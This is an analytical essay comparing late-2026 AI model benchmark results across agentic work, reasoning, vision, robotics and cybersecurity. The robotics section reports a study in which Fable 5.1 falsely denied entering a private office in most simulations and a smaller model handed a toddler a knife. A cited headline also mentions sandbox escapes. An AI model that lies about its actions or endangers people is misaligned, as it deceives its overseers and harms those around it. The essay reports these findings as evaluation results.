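AA-Briefcase more closely resembles the work of an analyst or consultant. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes four projects, each spread over several simulated weeks, with 91 tasks in total. Experts from companies including Google, McKinsey and Boston Consulting Group spent months writing them. The agent has to produce documents such as financial models and board presentations from nearly 2,000 source files, including exports of more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 Slack messages. The files are messy and sometimes contradict each other.

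AA-Briefcase's tasks are set in projects that span weeks, but a model does each task in a separate run and never sees its own earlier work. When a later task builds on an earlier one, Artificial Analysis may give every model the same reference files. A run can last up to 500 turns, but in June Opus 4.8 took only about 24 minutes per task. The benchmark therefore mainly tests whether a model can find and combine scattered information, and provides little evidence of whether it can keep a project on course for weeks.

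The grading has three parts:

- For the rubric, a language model checks the submission against one written requirement at a time, and passes or fails it with no partial credit.
- For analytical quality, a language model compares two submissions for the same task and picks the one with the deeper and better-structured analysis, or declares a tie.
- For presentation, a language model does the same but picks the more professional-looking submission.

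Artificial Analysis draws each judge from a panel of three models, one each from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, to limit bias towards a judge's own family. The rubric panel has older models than the comparison panel. The rubric judges aren't given the source files, so they can check whether a citation is specific and well formed, but not whether the source supports the cited claim.

The headline Elo score combines all three parts. Artificial Analysis includes the rubric by creating artificial matches between models and deciding them by their rubric results. The Elo score therefore already includes the rubric score that Anthropic prints above it.

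These scores are more independent than most in the launch table. Artificial Analysis keeps all 91 tasks private, so Anthropic could hardly have run the test alone. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Opus 5* (2026) reports that the firm tested Opus 5 at five effort settings before its July release. The firm probably had early access to Fable 5.2 as well.

### Why Fable 5.2 leads on the rubric and Opus 5.5 on Elo

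Fable 5.2 met 66.1% of the rubric's requirements and Opus 5.5 met 61.2%. On Elo, Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785. Putting the 15-point gap into the standard formula gives

P(Opus 5.5 beats Fable 5.2) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−15/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.917) ≈ 0.52

Hardly anyone would notice such a small advantage in daily use. By the same formula, Opus 5.5's 231-point lead over Astra means it would win 79 out of 100 comparisons.

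Since the Elo score already includes Fable's advantage on the rubric, Opus 5.5 must have done better on analysis, presentation or both. Suppose a board memo has 20 requirements, and Fable's version meets 14 while Opus's meets 13. Fable wins on the rubric, but Opus can win both of the other comparisons if its memo has a clearer argument and tidier charts. The rubric gives no credit for work beyond its list, and a judge comparing two documents may not notice that one has missed a requirement buried in an email.

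The two gradings diverge widely for some other models in the launch table. Carbon, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 have rubric scores between 61.2% and 61.8%, but their Elo scores are 1611, 1669 and 1800. Carbon has the highest rubric score of the three but the lowest Elo score, and would lose to Opus 5.5 about three times out of four.

Part of the reason may be how often a model checks its rendered pages. When AA-Briefcase came out, Artificial Analysis found that the models with the best presentation scores did this far more often than the others. Fable 5 checked its pages 21 times per task and Opus 4.8 did so 12 times, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview hardly ever did. These are older models, but if Carbon checks its pages as rarely as its predecessor, it could get the facts right and still submit an ugly slide.

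Judge bias may also affect the ranking. Opus 5, the direct predecessor of Opus 5.5, judges a third of the comparisons. Using a panel limits the effect of an Anthropic judge's bias against Astra and Carbon to some extent, but it doesn't specifically address bias between Claude models. Even a mild preference for the Opus style could decide the order because the gap is so small.

A later leaderboard, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1*, lists separate scores for each effort setting. It also includes Sonnet 5.5, a model below Opus in Anthropic's range that is not in the launch table.

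| Effort setting | Sonnet 5.5 | Opus 5.5 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| max | 1811 | 1796 | 1781 |
| xhigh | 1736 | 1758 | 1737 |
| high | — | 1681 | 1676 |

The scores at max have confidence intervals of about 10 points either way. If these are 95% intervals, Opus 5.5's lead over Fable 5.2 is almost two standard errors, which is suggestive but not conclusive. Sonnet 5.5, which Anthropic suggests for well-scoped everyday work, leads Fable 5.2, the company's most capable public model, by 30 points, and their intervals don't overlap.

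The effort setting matters much more than the choice between Opus and Fable. Fable 5.2 gains 105 points when effort is raised from high to max, enough to win about 65% of comparisons against itself at the lower setting. On FrontierCode 2.0, max brought no improvement over high. A possible reason for the difference is that unrequested additions can break a maintainer's rules but may look like thoroughness in a report.

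Fable's 4.9-point rubric lead is also uncertain, because it comes from one run of 91 tasks. If the gap between the two models has a standard deviation of 25 points across tasks, which is a guess, the standard error is 2.6 points and the lead is 1.9 standard errors. So the evidence that Fable follows instructions more completely is about as strong as the evidence that Opus produces the better document overall.

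Meeting every requirement is still hard. In June, Fable 5 led on the rubric but met all the criteria on only 3% of tasks. Artificial Analysis found that weaker models often missed relevant files or submitted unusable ones, while stronger models more often overlooked requirements. The stronger models passed about 55% of checks that needed only the task description, but about 40% of checks that needed five or more files.

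### GDPval-AA

Opus 5.5 also leads on GDPval-AA, which is not in the launch table. This benchmark uses tasks from GDPval, a dataset OpenAI released in September 2025. Artificial Analysis (2026) describes the tasks as self-contained pieces of work from 44 occupations. In one, an audio technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan that puts every microphone and loudspeaker in the right place and includes numbered lists of inputs and outputs. The agent can browse the web and run commands. The Elo scores come from judges who compare two models' results without knowing which model produced each one.

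On the leaderboard in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*, Opus 5.5 has 1866 points and Fable 5.2 has 1830, both at max. The 36-point gap gives Opus 5.5 about a 55% chance of winning a comparison between the two, but their intervals, 26 and 27 points either way, overlap. Muse Wonder Full from Meta (1857), Kimi K3.1 Pro (1856) and Sonnet 5.5 (1838) also rank above Fable 5.2, but by too little for the order to mean much. Fable 5.1 has 1767 points, so Fable 5.2 would beat it about 59% of the time.

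The original GDPval covers a broad range of occupations. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that a benchmark for the most expensive models should instead concentrate on the fields where those models are worth their price.

Neither GDPval-AA nor AA-Briefcase shows a lasting weakness in the Fable line. In June, Fable 5 led Opus 4.8 on GDPval-AA by 180 points, according to Artificial Analysis (2026). In July, Opus 5 beat Fable 5 on AA-Briefcase by 146 points. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Fable 5.1 ahead of Opus 5 on GDPval-AA by 29 points, within the margin of error. Opus 5.5 then passed Fable 5.1 on AA-Briefcase by 131 points. The newer model led in all four comparisons. Fable 5.2 broke this pattern, closing most of the gap with Opus 5.5 but not overtaking it. This fits Anthropic's advice to keep Fable for hard technical problems.

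### Computer use and finance

OSWorld 2.1 tests computer use, in which a model operates ordinary programs. Fable 5.2 came first with 89.3%, ahead of Opus 5.5 with 87.2%. Anthropic labels the row "offline set, partial", which probably means that the tasks need no internet access and that models earn partial credit. The lead is only 2.1 points, but both scores are near the maximum, and Fable 5.2 lost about a sixth fewer marks than Opus 5.5 (10.7% compared with 12.8%).

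In its launch announcement, Anthropic claims a new bar in "coding, finance, and the sciences", but the launch table contains no dedicated finance test. AutomationBench includes finance tasks, but Anthropic publishes only the overall result. On the product page, the line directly above the table mentions only coding and the sciences. Elsewhere on that page, Anthropic credits the model with catching subtle edge cases in quantitative finance and building reports that could take a week, but gives no score.

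### Long tasks, judges and kinds of work

Mowshowitz observes that Opus 5.5 still leads on GDPval-AA and the AA-Briefcase Elo score, "where a judge evaluates the deliverable", and that Fable's large gain on the RLI stands out. These results could mean that Fable 5.2 gains most on long unsupervised tasks and little where a judge rates the finished document. The evidence is in the table below.

| Test | Who or what grades the work | Fable 5.2 against Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 against Opus 5.5 |
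|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | People, against a professional's work | +23.4 points | +20.0 points |
| AutomationBench | A program | +20.0 points | +8.9 points |
| OSWorld 2.1 | Not stated in the launch table | +5.8 points | +2.1 points |
| AA-Briefcase, rubric | Language models, against a list | +4.6 points | +4.9 points |
| AA-Briefcase, Elo | Mostly language models, comparing two submissions | +116 Elo | −15 Elo |
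| GDPval-AA | Language models, comparing two submissions | +63 Elo | −36 Elo |

Task length doesn't explain the pattern well. AutomationBench has the second-largest gain, though its tasks are probably among the shortest here, with at most 50 turns in the version that Artificial Analysis runs. AA-Briefcase allows ten times as many turns, but its gain is much smaller. On FrontierSWE v2, where a run can take 20 hours, Fable 5.2 leads Opus 5.5 by 7.6 points, slightly less than on AutomationBench. Lack of supervision can't explain the pattern either, because agents also work without human help in AA-Briefcase.

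The claim about judges is also too broad. Fable 5.2's biggest lead comes from the RLI, where people judge finished work. Its gain of 116 Elo points over Fable 5.1 is also sizable, equivalent to winning about two comparisons out of three. The results support only the narrower finding that Fable 5.2 has no advantage over Opus 5.5 when language models compare the quality of the two models' documents.

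A rough calculation suggests that the RLI's pass-or-fail standard is not enough to explain the contrast with AA-Briefcase. The standard might exaggerate the contrast, because a small improvement can move many projects from fail to pass at once. But if the quality of each model's work follows a bell curve across projects, with the same spread for both, raising the pass rate from 21.3% to 41.3% takes an improvement of 0.58 standard deviations. A random project by Fable 5.2 would then be better than a random project by Opus 5.5 about 66% of the time, which is equivalent to a lead of about 114 Elo points, whereas Fable is 15 points behind on AA-Briefcase.

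The kind of work is a more likely explanation. Many RLI projects involve 3D models, architecture, animation or audio, and Anthropic describes Fable 5.2 as its best model for designing objects "for the real world and on screens". AA-Briefcase consists largely of spreadsheets, presentations and memos, where good writing matters more and Opus 5.5 was already strong. GDPval-AA fits this explanation less well because it includes visual tasks such as the stage plan, although these are mixed with work from dozens of other occupations.

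The other possible explanation is that human and machine judges prefer different things. Separate RLI results for each type of project would help show which explanation is right. If Fable's lead over Opus 5.5 disappeared on data analysis but stayed large on 3D design, the kind of work would be the main cause. If the lead were equally large on both, there would be more reason to doubt the language models that grade AA-Briefcase and GDPval-AA, and Artificial Analysis could check them by asking professionals to repeat a sample of the comparisons.

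## Reasoning, vision and robot-control benchmarks

In its launch announcement, Anthropic says the new models improve on earlier ones in "areas like coding, reasoning, and vision". The launch scores support the claims about reasoning and vision, but the gain in vision is much larger. Fable 5.2 scored 8.6 points higher than Fable 5.1 on Humanity's Last Exam, the only reasoning test in the launch table. It scored 28.6 points higher on Chartography, which tests chart reading, and 37.3 points higher on RoboDojo Sim, where the model steers a robot using camera images. It beat Opus 5.5 on these three tests by 6.5, 9.0 and 25.5 points, respectively.

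### Humanity's Last Exam

The Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI published Humanity's Last Exam in 2025. Specialists wrote its 2,500 questions, which cover mathematics, the sciences, the humanities and other subjects, and the organisers kept only those that the leading models at the time got wrong. One sample question is about the number of tendons that a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. Most questions need a short exact answer, and the rest are multiple choice. A language model checks the final answer against an official key, so a correct answer earns full credit even if the reasoning is bad.

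Fable 5.2 scored 74.2%, Opus 5.5 67.7%, Fable 5.1 65.6% and GPT-6 Astra 57.2%. Gemini 4 Carbon has no score. If Anthropic used all 2,500 questions, the standard error of the difference between Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 is about 1.3 points, so chance can't explain the 6.5-point lead. Fable 5.2 also improved on Fable 5.1 by 8.6 points, whereas Fable 5.1 improved on Fable 5 by only about one point, based on the 64.5% that CodingFleet, a site that reviews coding models, lists for Fable 5 in June.

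It is less clear that the improvement is in reasoning. The models had tools, and Anthropic's system card for Fable 5.1 lists this exam under "agentic search", next to tests of how well a model finds information. An appendix to the card contains a blocklist for the exam, presumably of websites where a model could find the answers. Someone who can search the literature on hummingbird anatomy needs much less reasoning to answer the tendon question than someone who can't. Fable 5.2 also beat Opus 5.5 by 9.8 points on WANDR, the launch table's search test, so better searching could account for a good part of its lead on the exam. A score without tools would help separate the two skills, but the launch table doesn't include one.

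The 17-point lead over Astra may partly reflect different test conditions. For the Fable 5.1 card, Anthropic generally took other developers' figures from their publications or public leaderboards, and ran only some of the tests itself. If it did the same in November, Astra may have had a different search tool, blocklist or limit on how long it could work.

Safeguards could also have affected the comparison with Fable 5.1, because some of the exam's biology questions may have triggered the fallback to an older model. In early testing, Anthropic found about 40% fewer blocked biology requests with Fable 5.2 than with Fable 5.1. The effect on the exam was probably small. If 8% of Fable 5.1's questions went to the older model, the rate that Artificial Analysis recorded for Fable 5 on its Intelligence Index, and the older model scored 30 points lower on them, Fable 5.1 would have lost 2.4 points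 overall. Reducing the blocks by 40% would recover only about one point.

Some of this exam's official answers are wrong, so a perfect model would score below 100%. In 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse estimated that published research contradicts about 29% of the official answers to the text-only chemistry and biology questions. Those two subjects make up a little under a fifth of the exam, so their wrong answers would lower a perfect model's score by about 5 points. Errors in other subjects would lower it further. Still, 74.2% is well below 95%, and the scores of the four models in the launch table span 17 points, so the exam is still useful for comparing them.

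The exam does little to test judgment, such as deciding which of several findings matters most. Mowshowitz quotes the new system card on an exercise in which expert teams worked on biological problems with Mythos 5.2. Anthropic found the model "highly capable of supporting literature review and computational analysis" but "poorly calibrated with regard to novelty". For example, it overestimated the novelty of a minor variation on existing work. A model with these strengths and weaknesses could do very well on an exam that allows searching and has one right answer per question.

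### Reasoning tests near their ceiling

Well before November, several older reasoning tests had stopped separating the best models. One is GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. According to CodingFleet, the leading models all scored between 91% and 95% on it in June. With so few questions, the standard error of the difference between two such models is about 2.5 points, so even the best and worst of them were hard to tell apart.

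Scores on the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), a contest of six proof problems for school students, were even closer to the maximum. In June, the AI newsletter Natural20 reported the results below for Mythos 5. A dash means the newsletter's comparison has no score for that model.

| Test | Mythos 5 | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| USAMO 2026 | 99.8% | — | — |
| ArXivMath (questions from recent mathematics papers) | 78.5% | 71.5% | — |
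| RiemannBench (advanced mathematics) | 55% | — | 34% |
| CritPt (research-level physics) | 28.6% | 27.1% | 20.9% |

Mythos 5 scored 99.8% on the olympiad at medium, high and extra-high effort. That leaves almost no room for more thinking or a better model to raise the score, so the olympiad would be useless for comparing Fable 5.2 with Fable 5.1. CritPt had the most room for improvement in June, but Mythos 5 and GPT-5.5 were only 1.5 points apart on it, so a test with room for higher scores doesn't necessarily separate models.

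The launch table for Fable 5.2 omits three tests that Anthropic ran on Fable 5.1: ArXivMath, ARC-AGI (abstract puzzles whose rules the model has to infer), and CritPT-Corrected, a version of the physics test. The word "Corrected" suggests that someone had fixed faulty questions or answers, so scores on that version shouldn't be compared with the June figures. Anthropic's other evidence of better reasoning at launch, such as solutions to two open problems in black-hole physics, consists of demonstrations rather than benchmark scores.

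The case for improved reasoning therefore depends heavily on one exam that also rewards good searching. The coding and science results make the claim more plausible, because a model probably couldn't gain 22 points on Terminal-Bench-Science without reasoning better. But those results also depend on programming skill and persistence, so they can't show how much of the improvement came from reasoning.

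### Long context

A model's context window is the amount of text it can take into account at once. Fable 5.2 has a window of one million tokens and can write up to 128,000 tokens in one response, the same limits as Fable 5.1. The launch table has no test of how well the model uses the full window. The only test listed under long context in the Fable 5.1 card is ProgramBench.

The context window also limits how long an agent can work, because every file it reads and every command it runs adds text. If each step adds 8,000 tokens, a million-token window fills after about 125 steps. The harness can then summarise or delete older material, but the agent may lose details that it needs later. An agent that has no information about the remaining space may start a task too large to finish, or stop early to avoid running out when most of the window is still free.

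Aleinikov, who checked his article against the system card, sums up the lesson of the million-token window as "give the agent a fuel gauge". The harness would count the tokens and regularly show the model how many remain, which takes only a few words per step. *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's guide for developers, lists turns that end before the work is done as one problem. Possible causes include a wrong estimate of the remaining space and wrongly classifying the task as finished.

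If a running count helps, long-context scores depend on the harness as well as the model, and a model could outscore a rival simply because only its harness displays the count. The launch table doesn't include the size of this effect, so a developer deciding whether to add the count would have to run the same long job with and without it.

### Reading charts

In Chartography, the model gets images of charts and has to answer questions about them. The launch table shows scores for the variant without tools, in which the model can't enlarge part of an image or write a program to measure distances in it. It has to judge positions by eye, so to speak. If the top of a bar is three fifths of the way from the gridline for 40 to the gridline for 60, the value is

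40 + 0.6 × (60 − 40) = 52

On a logarithmic axis, where equal distances stand for equal ratios, the same position between the lines for 10 and 100 means

10 × (100 / 10)^0.6 ≈ 40

A model that overlooks the type of axis would answer 64 instead of 40. Chart tests usually accept answers within a margin of error, because nobody can read a value exactly from a picture. The older ChartQA, for instance, allows 5%. Scores depend strongly on this margin, and Anthropic doesn't state it for Chartography in the launch table.

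Fable 5.2 scored 73.4%, Carbon 72.5%, Astra 71.0%, Opus 5.5 64.4% and Fable 5.1 44.8%. The top three are practically tied. The test would need about 19,500 questions for Fable 5.2's 0.9-point lead over Carbon to equal two standard errors, assuming each answer is marked either right or wrong and the two models' errors are independent.

Fable 5.1 scored 26 points below Astra, which came out two days later. Opus 5.5 closed most of that gap in September, and Fable 5.2 closed the rest. The top three models now have scores too close to rank, and the older Claude models are clearly behind them. None of the five models is close to 100%, so the test could still show a difference if one of them improved.

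The result is also a reason to be careful with general claims about vision. According to Natural20, Anthropic called Fable 5 state of the art on vision-heavy tasks in June and said it could extract precise numbers from dense scientific figures. Less than three months later, its successor answered fewer than half of the Chartography questions correctly. A model can read some dense figures well and still fail on many ordinary charts, but the June claim would have misled a buyer about how reliably Fable read charts. The November claim of improved vision is better supported, because it comes with a 28.6-point rise in score.

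OSWorld 2.1, the computer-use test, also relies on vision, because the model has to find buttons and menus in screenshots. Fable 5.1 already scored 83.5% on it despite being far worse at charts, so reading screenshots evidently requires less precise vision than reading charts.

### Computer-aided design and 3D scenes

The launch table for Fable 5.2 has no score for computer-aided design (CAD), although Anthropic promotes the model for designing physical objects. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on a CAD benchmark called BenchCAD and listed it among the multimodal tests, which involve images as well as text.

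In CAD tests for language models, the model typically sees a drawing or a picture of a part and writes a program that builds it. The grader runs the program and compares the resulting shape with the correct one. A common measure is the volume that the two shapes share, divided by the volume that they cover together:

overlap = volume(A ∩ B) / volume(A ∪ B)

This measure can be too generous. If a model draws a 100 × 50 × 5 mm metal plate but leaves out its only hole, meant for a 4 mm bolt, the overlap is still 99.7%, but nobody can bolt the part on. A good CAD test therefore needs further checks, and readers need to know what they are. Anthropic uses its own version of BenchCAD, so its scores are not directly comparable with those of a laboratory that uses the original. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its description of how it graded the answers.

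AA-3D, an independent test by Artificial Analysis, measures a related skill by having models build interactive 3D scenes for 55 tasks. EconoTimes' *Claude Fable 5.2 Tops 3D Scene Benchmark With 1,271 Elo* (2026) gives the standings on the day after the launch. Fable 5.2 came first with 1271 points, ahead of Sonnet 5.5 with 1204 and Opus 5.5 with 1202. The 95% confidence intervals for Fable (1246 to 1297) and Sonnet (1176 to 1232) don't overlap, so the lead is unlikely to be due to chance. Under the standard Elo formula, Fable 5.2 would beat Opus 5.5 in about 60% of direct comparisons.

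Fable 5.2's large lead on the Remote Labor Index may come from the kind of work it tests, which includes many 3D projects. The AA-3D result supports this explanation, as does Opus 5.5's slight lead on documents. However, building a 3D scene mainly means writing code for it, so a high score doesn't show that the model can take measurements from a drawing or that a workshop could make the object.

### RoboDojo

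RoboDojo is a public benchmark in which an AI system controls a simulated robot with two arms. The system works from camera images, so it has to recognise the objects, judge where they are and decide how to move the arms. A language model needs a harness to control the robot. Typically, the harness sends the model the task and the latest images, and the model replies with a command, such as moving the left gripper to a certain point. The harness converts the command into joint movements, the simulator calculates the result, and the model gets new images. This repeats until the robot completes the task or reaches a limit.

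Fable 5.2 scored 64.9%. Vonk reports a rise from 27.6% without naming the earlier model, which was Fable 5.1 according to the launch table. Opus 5.5 had already achieved nearly a third of that rise, with a score of 39.4%. Astra scored 29.8%, and Carbon has no score. Fable 5.2's lead over Opus 5.5 is too large to be noise, since it would be almost four standard errors even with only 100 attempts per model.

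Vonk attributes this result, like the one on the Remote Labor Index, to a gain on long, unsupervised work. But task length doesn't explain it well here either, because moving objects with a robot arm need not take long. Better spatial understanding is a more plausible explanation, since Fable 5.2 also made large gains on charts and leads on 3D scenes, but it can't be the whole reason. Astra reads charts almost as well as Fable 5.2 but scored less than half as much on RoboDojo, so reading images accurately isn't enough to control a robot well.

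Anthropic says in its launch announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes at length, that Fable 5.2 "outperformed other frontier models that were run on the same harness". In the launch table, the only such model from another company is Astra. Anthropic's post on X omits the condition about the harness and refers to "other models", which is a broader claim than the table supports because Carbon is missing from the row.

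Anthropic ran this test itself, using one harness for all models, which is fairer than comparing results from different harnesses. But if its engineers adjusted the instructions and command format until Claude handled them well, Astra would have been at a disadvantage even with the same software. This is a serious possibility, because Astra's score of 29.8% on RoboDojo is oddly low given its results elsewhere. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) cites two studies in which Astra beat the best specialised systems at handling objects. The RoboDojo tasks may simply have been harder, but an independent run with a harness that OpenAI had approved would be a much better test.

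In the second comparison, Fable 5.2 beat "most AI systems built specifically to control robots". Many of these are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. "Most" implies that at least one did as well as Fable 5.2 or better. These systems don't need a harness to translate text commands, so their scores probably come from the benchmark's public results rather than Anthropic's own runs. They may also have trained on demonstrations of similar tasks, which would make Fable's result more impressive. Anthropic says the model's robotics skills extend to tasks it never explicitly trained on, but that statement is about robotics in general and may not apply to RoboDojo.

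Alex Albert of Anthropic said of the launch that "robotics will fall to the bitter lesson too". The bitter lesson is computer scientist Rich Sutton's observation that general methods with more computing power tend to overtake specialised ones. Fable 5.2 is a general model that beat most specialist models on a robotics test, which is good evidence for Albert's view. The evidence would be stronger if Fable 5.2 had beaten all of them, and on real robots.

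### What a simulation leaves untested

A simulator only approximates the physics of contact. Real objects, especially cloth and cables, slip, bend and get stuck in ways that are hard to calculate. Real cameras get dirty or shift slightly out of position, and motors wear out. A model can learn or exploit movements that work in the simulator but fail on a workbench.

Another problem is that a language model may need several seconds for each decision. A simulator can wait, but on a real robot, a cup that has started to tip will have fallen before the next command arrives. If RoboDojo pauses while the model thinks, its scores don't reflect this delay. Fable 5.2 generates text faster than Fable 5.1, but in that case the extra speed would not raise its score.

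One way to avoid the delay is to have the model write a program in advance. EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Robot Programs Succeed in 221 of 240 Trials* (2026) covers an experiment by the ACE-CaP Team on a real robot with two arms and three cameras. The team developed control programs with Opus 5.5, then ran each of eight tasks 30 times without the model running. The programs succeeded in 92.1% of the trials, while Opus 5.5 scored 39.4% on RoboDojo. Because the tasks were different, these figures don't show that real robots are easier to control, but they do show that a model with a low RoboDojo score can still do useful work on a real robot, at least on a few tasks it can prepare for. The average could also hide poor results on one task. If all 19 failures had happened on the same task, its success rate would have been only 37%.

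Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) introduces a test of whether models can cope with new surroundings, using a simulated humanoid robot and ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises every task five times and may keep only the notes and code it wrote. It then faces ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and task details, so a program that works only in the practice room will fail. The firm had already begun testing models on physical robot arms in October.

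A success rate also doesn't measure what a robot does wrong while completing a task, such as going through a private office to fetch the right object. Bhamidipaty and colleagues compared how five Claude models behaved in six everyday situations, first as written hypotheticals and then in control of a simulated robot. The models nearly always behaved well in the written versions, but they often misunderstood their surroundings when controlling the robot. Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 simulations. In 62 of 100, Fable 5.1 denied having entered a private office, although it knew or suspected that it had. The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so these are not the rates to expect in a home or an office.

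## Cybersecurity and biology results for Mythos 5.2

In three rows of the launch table, the Fable 5.2 column shows scores for Mythos 5.2. Two of the rows are cybersecurity tests, CyScenarioBench and CVE Rediscovery, and the third is a protein-design test. Anthropic labels the cells, but a reader skimming the column could easily credit the scores to Fable 5.2. Vonk warned on launch day that these scores belong to a version ordinary users can't get.

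### Why Fable 5.2 has no scores here

A score for Fable 5.2 in these rows would mostly measure its safeguards, which would block many of the tasks. If the testers had set up the fallback, much of the score would come from Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, the older models that answer blocked requests. Otherwise, the blocked tasks would presumably count as failures.

Long tasks make the problem worse, because a single blocked request can spoil a whole run. Suppose a scenario takes 20 steps and the safeguards have a 5% chance of blocking each one. The chance that a run gets through without a block is

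0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

so nearly two thirds of the runs would hit at least one.

The same rows list Opus 5.5 "without safeguards", a version that ordinary Opus users don't get either. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5.5 describes the cybersecurity safeguards as about as robust as those on Fable 5.1, and the biological safeguards as the same. At the September release, Anthropic had also temporarily widened its margin against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) while it worked on blocking fewer harmless requests. A subscriber who switches from Fable to Opus therefore shouldn't expect the Opus scores in these rows.

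The scores matter most to organisations that have passed one of the verification programs. Anthropic's product page, *Claude Mythos 5.2*, describes the restricted version as the company's most capable model for cybersecurity and life sciences research. Security teams can also apply for advanced cybersecurity capabilities on Opus 5.5, which costs half as much per token. But the "adjusted safeguards" Anthropic offers verified teams may still block some requests, so their version of Opus 5.5 could fall short of the published scores. Anthropic doesn't state in the table's footnotes whether Mythos 5.2 ran with its own looser safeguards or with none. If it ran with safeguards, the table may slightly understate its lead over an unrestricted Opus 5.5.

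The table below shows Mythos 5.2's lead on each test. Anthropic's launch table doesn't include the number of tasks, so the last column shows how many independent pass-or-fail attempts each model would need for the lead over Opus 5.5 to equal two standard errors.

| Test | Mythos 5.2 | Lead over Mythos 5.1 | Lead over Opus 5.5 | Attempts needed per model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | 76.3% | 14.6 points | 8.7 points | about 210 |
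| CVE Rediscovery | 89.6% | 11.3 points | 8.3 points | about 140 |
| De novo binder design, 24 hours | 85.1% | 6.0 points | 2.5 points | about 1,730 |

Opus 5.5 had already outscored the 5.1 generation on all three tests, as it had in most of the launch table. Anthropic reported in September that Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity evaluation in its system card.

### CyScenarioBench

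The security firm Irregular designed CyScenarioBench to measure whether a model can combine cybersecurity skills in one long operation, where an early mistake affects everything that follows. Many cybersecurity benchmarks consist of short, separate exercises, and a model can do well on each of them and still fail in a long operation that requires the same skills.

Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft on the method, describes simulated organisations with networks, websites, security monitoring and staff. The model has to pursue a goal through many dependent steps, choosing between routes, staying within set limits and recovering when something goes wrong. Irregular bases the scenarios on real incidents but builds each environment from scratch and keeps it private, so a model can't succeed by remembering a published solution.

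The benchmark has three levels: single tasks, sequences of steps, and complete simulated campaigns. The launch table gives only one percentage per model, so it doesn't show whether Mythos 5.2 gained mainly on the sequences or on the full campaigns, which are a better guide to what it could do alone. Irregular also wants to know how much a model helps novices, who may become able to do something new, whereas experts may only save time. A score for a model working by itself doesn't measure that help directly.

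Anthropic's three models presumably faced the same tasks, so their scores are reasonably comparable. The gain over Mythos 5.1 would equal two standard errors with about 80 independent attempts per model, but the lead over Opus 5.5 would reach that level only with about 210. Elaborate scenarios are expensive to build, so the test may well have fewer than 210, and repeated attempts at the same scenario are only a partial substitute for new ones.

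Irregular acknowledges that simulations can't fully reproduce real systems, defenders and human behaviour, and that the benchmark doesn't yet properly cover several copies of a model working together. The second gap matters for Mythos 5.2 because Anthropic promotes the same underlying model as its strongest at coordinating subagents, which are copies of a model that work on parts of a task. The score could therefore understate what the model can do in a larger system, but real defenders may be harder to deal with than simulated ones.

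### The loose comparison with GPT-6 Cyber

In the launch table, OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber scores 61%, 15.3 points below Mythos 5.2. Each company's scores come from its own set of tasks, and Franzen points out that this makes the comparison looser.

The two companies' models were in effect tested on different sets of CyScenarioBench tasks. If OpenAI's tasks were harder, GPT-6 Cyber could be as good as Mythos 5.2 or better, and if they were easier, its real deficit would be larger than 15 points. Differences in difficulty can easily change scores by that much. Between versions 1.1 and 2.0 of FrontierCode, the scores of eight models fell by 9 to 27 points. Cognition made that test harder on purpose, whereas nobody has said that either set of CyScenarioBench tasks is meant to be harder. Still, Irregular builds its environments from scratch, so two sets could differ considerably in difficulty unintentionally.

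Running one model on both task sets would give a rough correction. If Opus 5.5 scored a hypothetical 55% on OpenAI's tasks, against 67.6% on Anthropic's, OpenAI's set would be about 12.6 points harder for that model, and correcting for that would remove most of the gap between Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Cyber. Without such a result, the row is decent evidence that Mythos 5.2 improved on Anthropic's earlier models but weak evidence that it beats OpenAI's.

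### Finding vulnerabilities

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could exploit. CVE stands for Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, a public catalogue of known flaws, so CVE Rediscovery evidently tests whether a model can find flaws that people have already reported.

Known flaws are convenient for testing because there is a right answer to check against. But a model's training data may describe some of them, and a newer model's may describe more. The test also can't include undiscovered flaws, which security teams most want to find.

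Anthropic's other statements on vulnerabilities are harder to reconcile. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*, reports that the company says the new model is better at finding vulnerabilities. Yet Vonk quotes a footnote in which Anthropic, based on its internal tests, rates the model's ability to find them as "roughly on par with Opus 5.5". In the same footnote, Anthropic says the high vulnerability counts came from one tester's audit.

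The baseline explains part of the difference. Opus 5.5 was already at least as good as Mythos 5.1 at these tasks, so a new model could improve on Mythos 5.1 and still only match Opus 5.5. But the baseline doesn't explain the CVE Rediscovery row, where Mythos 5.2 missed 10.4% of the marks and Opus 5.5 missed 18.7%. Few people would call 44% fewer misses "roughly on par". Perhaps the footnote refers to other evaluations, such as searches for unknown flaws, where the two models did about equally well. Or Anthropic may consider the 8.3-point lead too uncertain to count, which would be reasonable if the test had far fewer than 140 tasks.

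The tester's audit is weak evidence that Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5. The number of flaws a model finds depends on how much code it searches, how bad that code is, how long it works and whether anyone removes duplicates and false alarms. A high count can be very useful to the owner of the code, but it doesn't show that Opus would have found fewer flaws unless the tester also ran Opus on the same code with the same budget.

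The footnote gives a verified team that mainly wants to find flaws in its own software a good reason to try Opus 5.5 first. The case for Mythos 5.2 is stronger when the work is a long operation with many dependent steps, such as an authorised test of a company's defences, because CyScenarioBench is closer to that work.

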